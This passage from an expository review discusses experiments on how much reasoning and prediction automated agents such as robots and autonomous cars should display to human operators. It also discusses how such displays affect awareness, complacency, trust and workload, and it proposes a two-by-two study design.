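Only two of the 17 studies found that more information increased workload. In one, the experimenters attributed the increase to the extra text people had to read. Null results for situation awareness were common. In one experiment, for example, a robot reported what it saw and did, such as turning left because of an obstacle on the right. Telling people that it was turning to avoid a collision did not improve their awareness, perhaps because they could have guessed the reason.

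Some of the disagreement comes from how studies measured awareness. In one study, people showed better awareness when they answered factual questions during pauses in the task, but they did not rate their own awareness higher. According to the review, self-ratings may reflect confidence more than knowledge.

### Levels that are always added in the same order

All 17 experiments in the review were cumulative, meaning they compared less information with more. Studies based on Chen and colleagues' levels usually added reasons to goals, and then added projections. If the fullest display gives the best results, the cause may be the projections, the combination, or simply the larger amount of information.

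*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports an experiment on a robot that carries supplies for soldiers. People saw four displays, each with more information than the last. Adding projections to reasons helped people predict the robot's future state and understand its reasons, which the display had already given. Perhaps a reason such as saving time makes more sense next to a prediction of how much time the robot will lose. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit. Nobody saw projections without reasons, so comparing the displays shows what projections add to reasons but not what they do alone.

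Other experiments varied only the reasons. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied whether the amount of reasoning a program gives affects complacency, the tendency to follow the program without checking it. Participants guided a convoy while a program called RoboLeader suggested route changes. RoboLeader gave either no reason, a reason such as dense fog ahead, or a reason along with the age of the report behind it.

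In the first experiment, participants had information about their original route but none about the new one. Giving a reason reduced complacency and improved their choice of route without increasing workload. Adding the age of the report removed these gains, possibly because people didn't know how to interpret fog reported an hour ago. Trust was higher in the two conditions where people performed worse, so choosing a display by trust would have led to worse performance.

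In the second experiment, where participants had information about both routes, reasons didn't seem to help anyone much, and they hurt the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency. Reasons may be most useful when they give people information they don't already have.

### A two-by-two design

An experiment needs four groups to separate the effect of goals from the effect of projections. For the delivery robot, every group would see the proposed route. The first group would see nothing else, the second would also see the weights, the third would also see the projected minutes, collisions and rooms, and the fourth would see both the weights and the projections. Let $y$ be the percentage of correct decisions in each group.

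| | Projections hidden | Projections shown |
|---|---|---|
| Weights hidden | $y_{00}$ | $y_{01}$ |
| Weights shown | $y_{10}$ | $y_{11}$ |

A cumulative experiment leaves out $y_{01}$. Suppose it finds 60 per cent for the route alone, 65 per cent with the weights and 80 per cent with both. Projections seem to be worth 15 points, but this is true only for people who have seen the weights. To find out whether the weights matter to that gain, the experimenter needs the interaction:

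$$(y_{11} - y_{10}) - (y_{01} - y_{00})$$

| Possible result for projections alone | Interaction | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −5 | Weights add nothing once people have projections |
| 75% | 0 | Weights and projections help independently |
| 60% | 15 | Projections help only people who also know the weights |

A designer with a small screen would choose differently in each case, but the cumulative experiment would give the same three figures in all of them.

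The planner in such an experiment should sometimes have the wrong weights and sometimes make wrong predictions. If all its errors were wrong predictions, as in the vehicle task, participants would have no wrong weights to find, and displaying the weights would seem less useful than it is. Participants would also need their own priorities to compare with the weights, and some independent knowledge of the building to compare with the predictions.

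An experimenter could show operators the weights without any projections, but it would be harder to vary reasons and projections independently. The reason for choosing B over A compares the predicted outcomes of both routes, so it already contains projections. Removing the numbers and saying only that B is safer would make the reason vaguer as well as reducing the projections.

The design has two drawbacks. The group with both kinds of information has more to read, so the other groups may need a panel of irrelevant facts, such as the robot's serial number, to make the comparison fair. The interaction has twice the standard error of the average effect of projections, so estimating it as precisely takes four times as many people.

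### Explaining a car's behaviour by its purpose

The vehicle experiments conveyed reasons mainly through scores and symbols, but people usually explain behaviour in sentences. To find out which kinds of sentence they prefer, *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues, 2025) showed 54 people short animations of traffic from above. For each animation, participants learned where a blue car was going and then wrote about its behaviour in four ways. The examples here are simplified.

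| Type | Example for a car that stops at a crossing |
|---|---|
| Purpose | It stopped to keep the pedestrians safe. |
| Mechanism | It stopped because pedestrians were waiting. |
| Counterfactual | Without the pedestrians, it would have driven on. |
| Description | It turned right and stopped. |

Another 382 people rated the explanations separately from the descriptions. They judged whether each explanation was satisfying, complete and detailed enough, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a quality score. Explanations written to give a purpose or a mechanism scored higher than counterfactuals, with coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10. Both differences were small but statistically reliable.

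An explanation's content mattered more than its writer's intent. The more a rater thought an explanation referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions, the higher they rated its quality. This perception predicted quality better than references to other road users or the road layout, and the pattern held even for explanations that writers had meant as mechanistic or counterfactual. The same was true when raters judged whether an explanation helped them decide when to trust the car.

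People also mentioned purposes without prompting. Of 361 plain descriptions, 138 contained phrases such as "in order to". Half the writers thought the car was self-driving, while the other half read only that it was a car. This did not significantly affect how much their explanations referred to purpose or how highly people rated the explanations.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to counterfactuals because writers had to describe changes that would make the car act differently, but raters judged the answers as explanations of why it acted as it did. Gyevnar and colleagues also cite earlier research on simple programs, such as one that decides whether a driver is over the alcohol limit. In that research, counterfactuals satisfied people more than mechanistic explanations did and better helped them predict the program's decisions.

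The participants only rated explanations, so the study doesn't show whether purposes help anyone predict what a car will do or spot a mistake. The cars were animations without a planner, so nobody could check a stated purpose against an objective function. For the delivery robot, people would probably rate "it took route B to avoid a collision" highly, but that explanation doesn't include the collision weight. A user who wants to know what happens when route B closes would learn more from a counterfactual.

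### From students to trained operators

Most of this evidence comes from people who had never done the job. Of the 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, 12 used non-experts, typically students or local residents. Four used people with relevant experience, but two of those used car drivers. The other two used professional operators, with airline pilots in one and licensed nuclear operators in the other. Sample sizes across the review ranged from 10 to 176.

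The nuclear study, by Skraaning and Jamieson, had three experiments. In the first two, displays showed what the automation was doing to individual pieces of equipment, often next to the equipment on the screen. Operators responded faster, noticed more problems and reported less workload. In the second experiment, they also rated their awareness higher when spoken messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

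The third experiment gave operators separate screens about a program that ran the whole plant during a start-up. The operators did not perform better overall, and they detected fewer problems and checked the system less. The review suggests that the new screens drew attention away from the plant. A student doing one task on one monitor would not face this problem, so a display that works in the vehicle task could still fail in a control room.

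The pilots had to check a program's recommendations for where to divert aircraft. When the program was more transparent, they checked them less. This could mean that the display had already answered their questions or that they had become complacent, and the number of checks alone can't show which.

Practice might make fuller displays more useful to professionals than to students. In Tatasciore and colleagues' second experiment, the displays made no difference in the first block of missions. Among people who used them in the third block, those with the high display had a higher $d'$ than those with the low one ($d = 0.60$) and made faster decisions. These comparisons involved only about 58 people, but they suggest that people need time to learn to use the extra information, so short experiments may underestimate its value.

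Other features of the laboratory probably make checking easier than it is at work. In the vehicle task, a careful student could catch a mistake by doing arithmetic with the information on the screen, whereas the delivery robot's operator might need to know about boxes that aren't shown on any display. The Recommender also gave bad advice or wrong information often enough to keep people alert. A planner that fails once in a thousand deliveries would give its operator much less reason to check, and Gegoff and colleagues' results suggest that people already check less when a program is right nine times out of ten.

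Participants in the vehicle task were also told after every mission whether they had been right. In practice, an operator who rejects route B and sends the robot along C sees only what happened on C, and may never learn whether rejecting B was a mistake.
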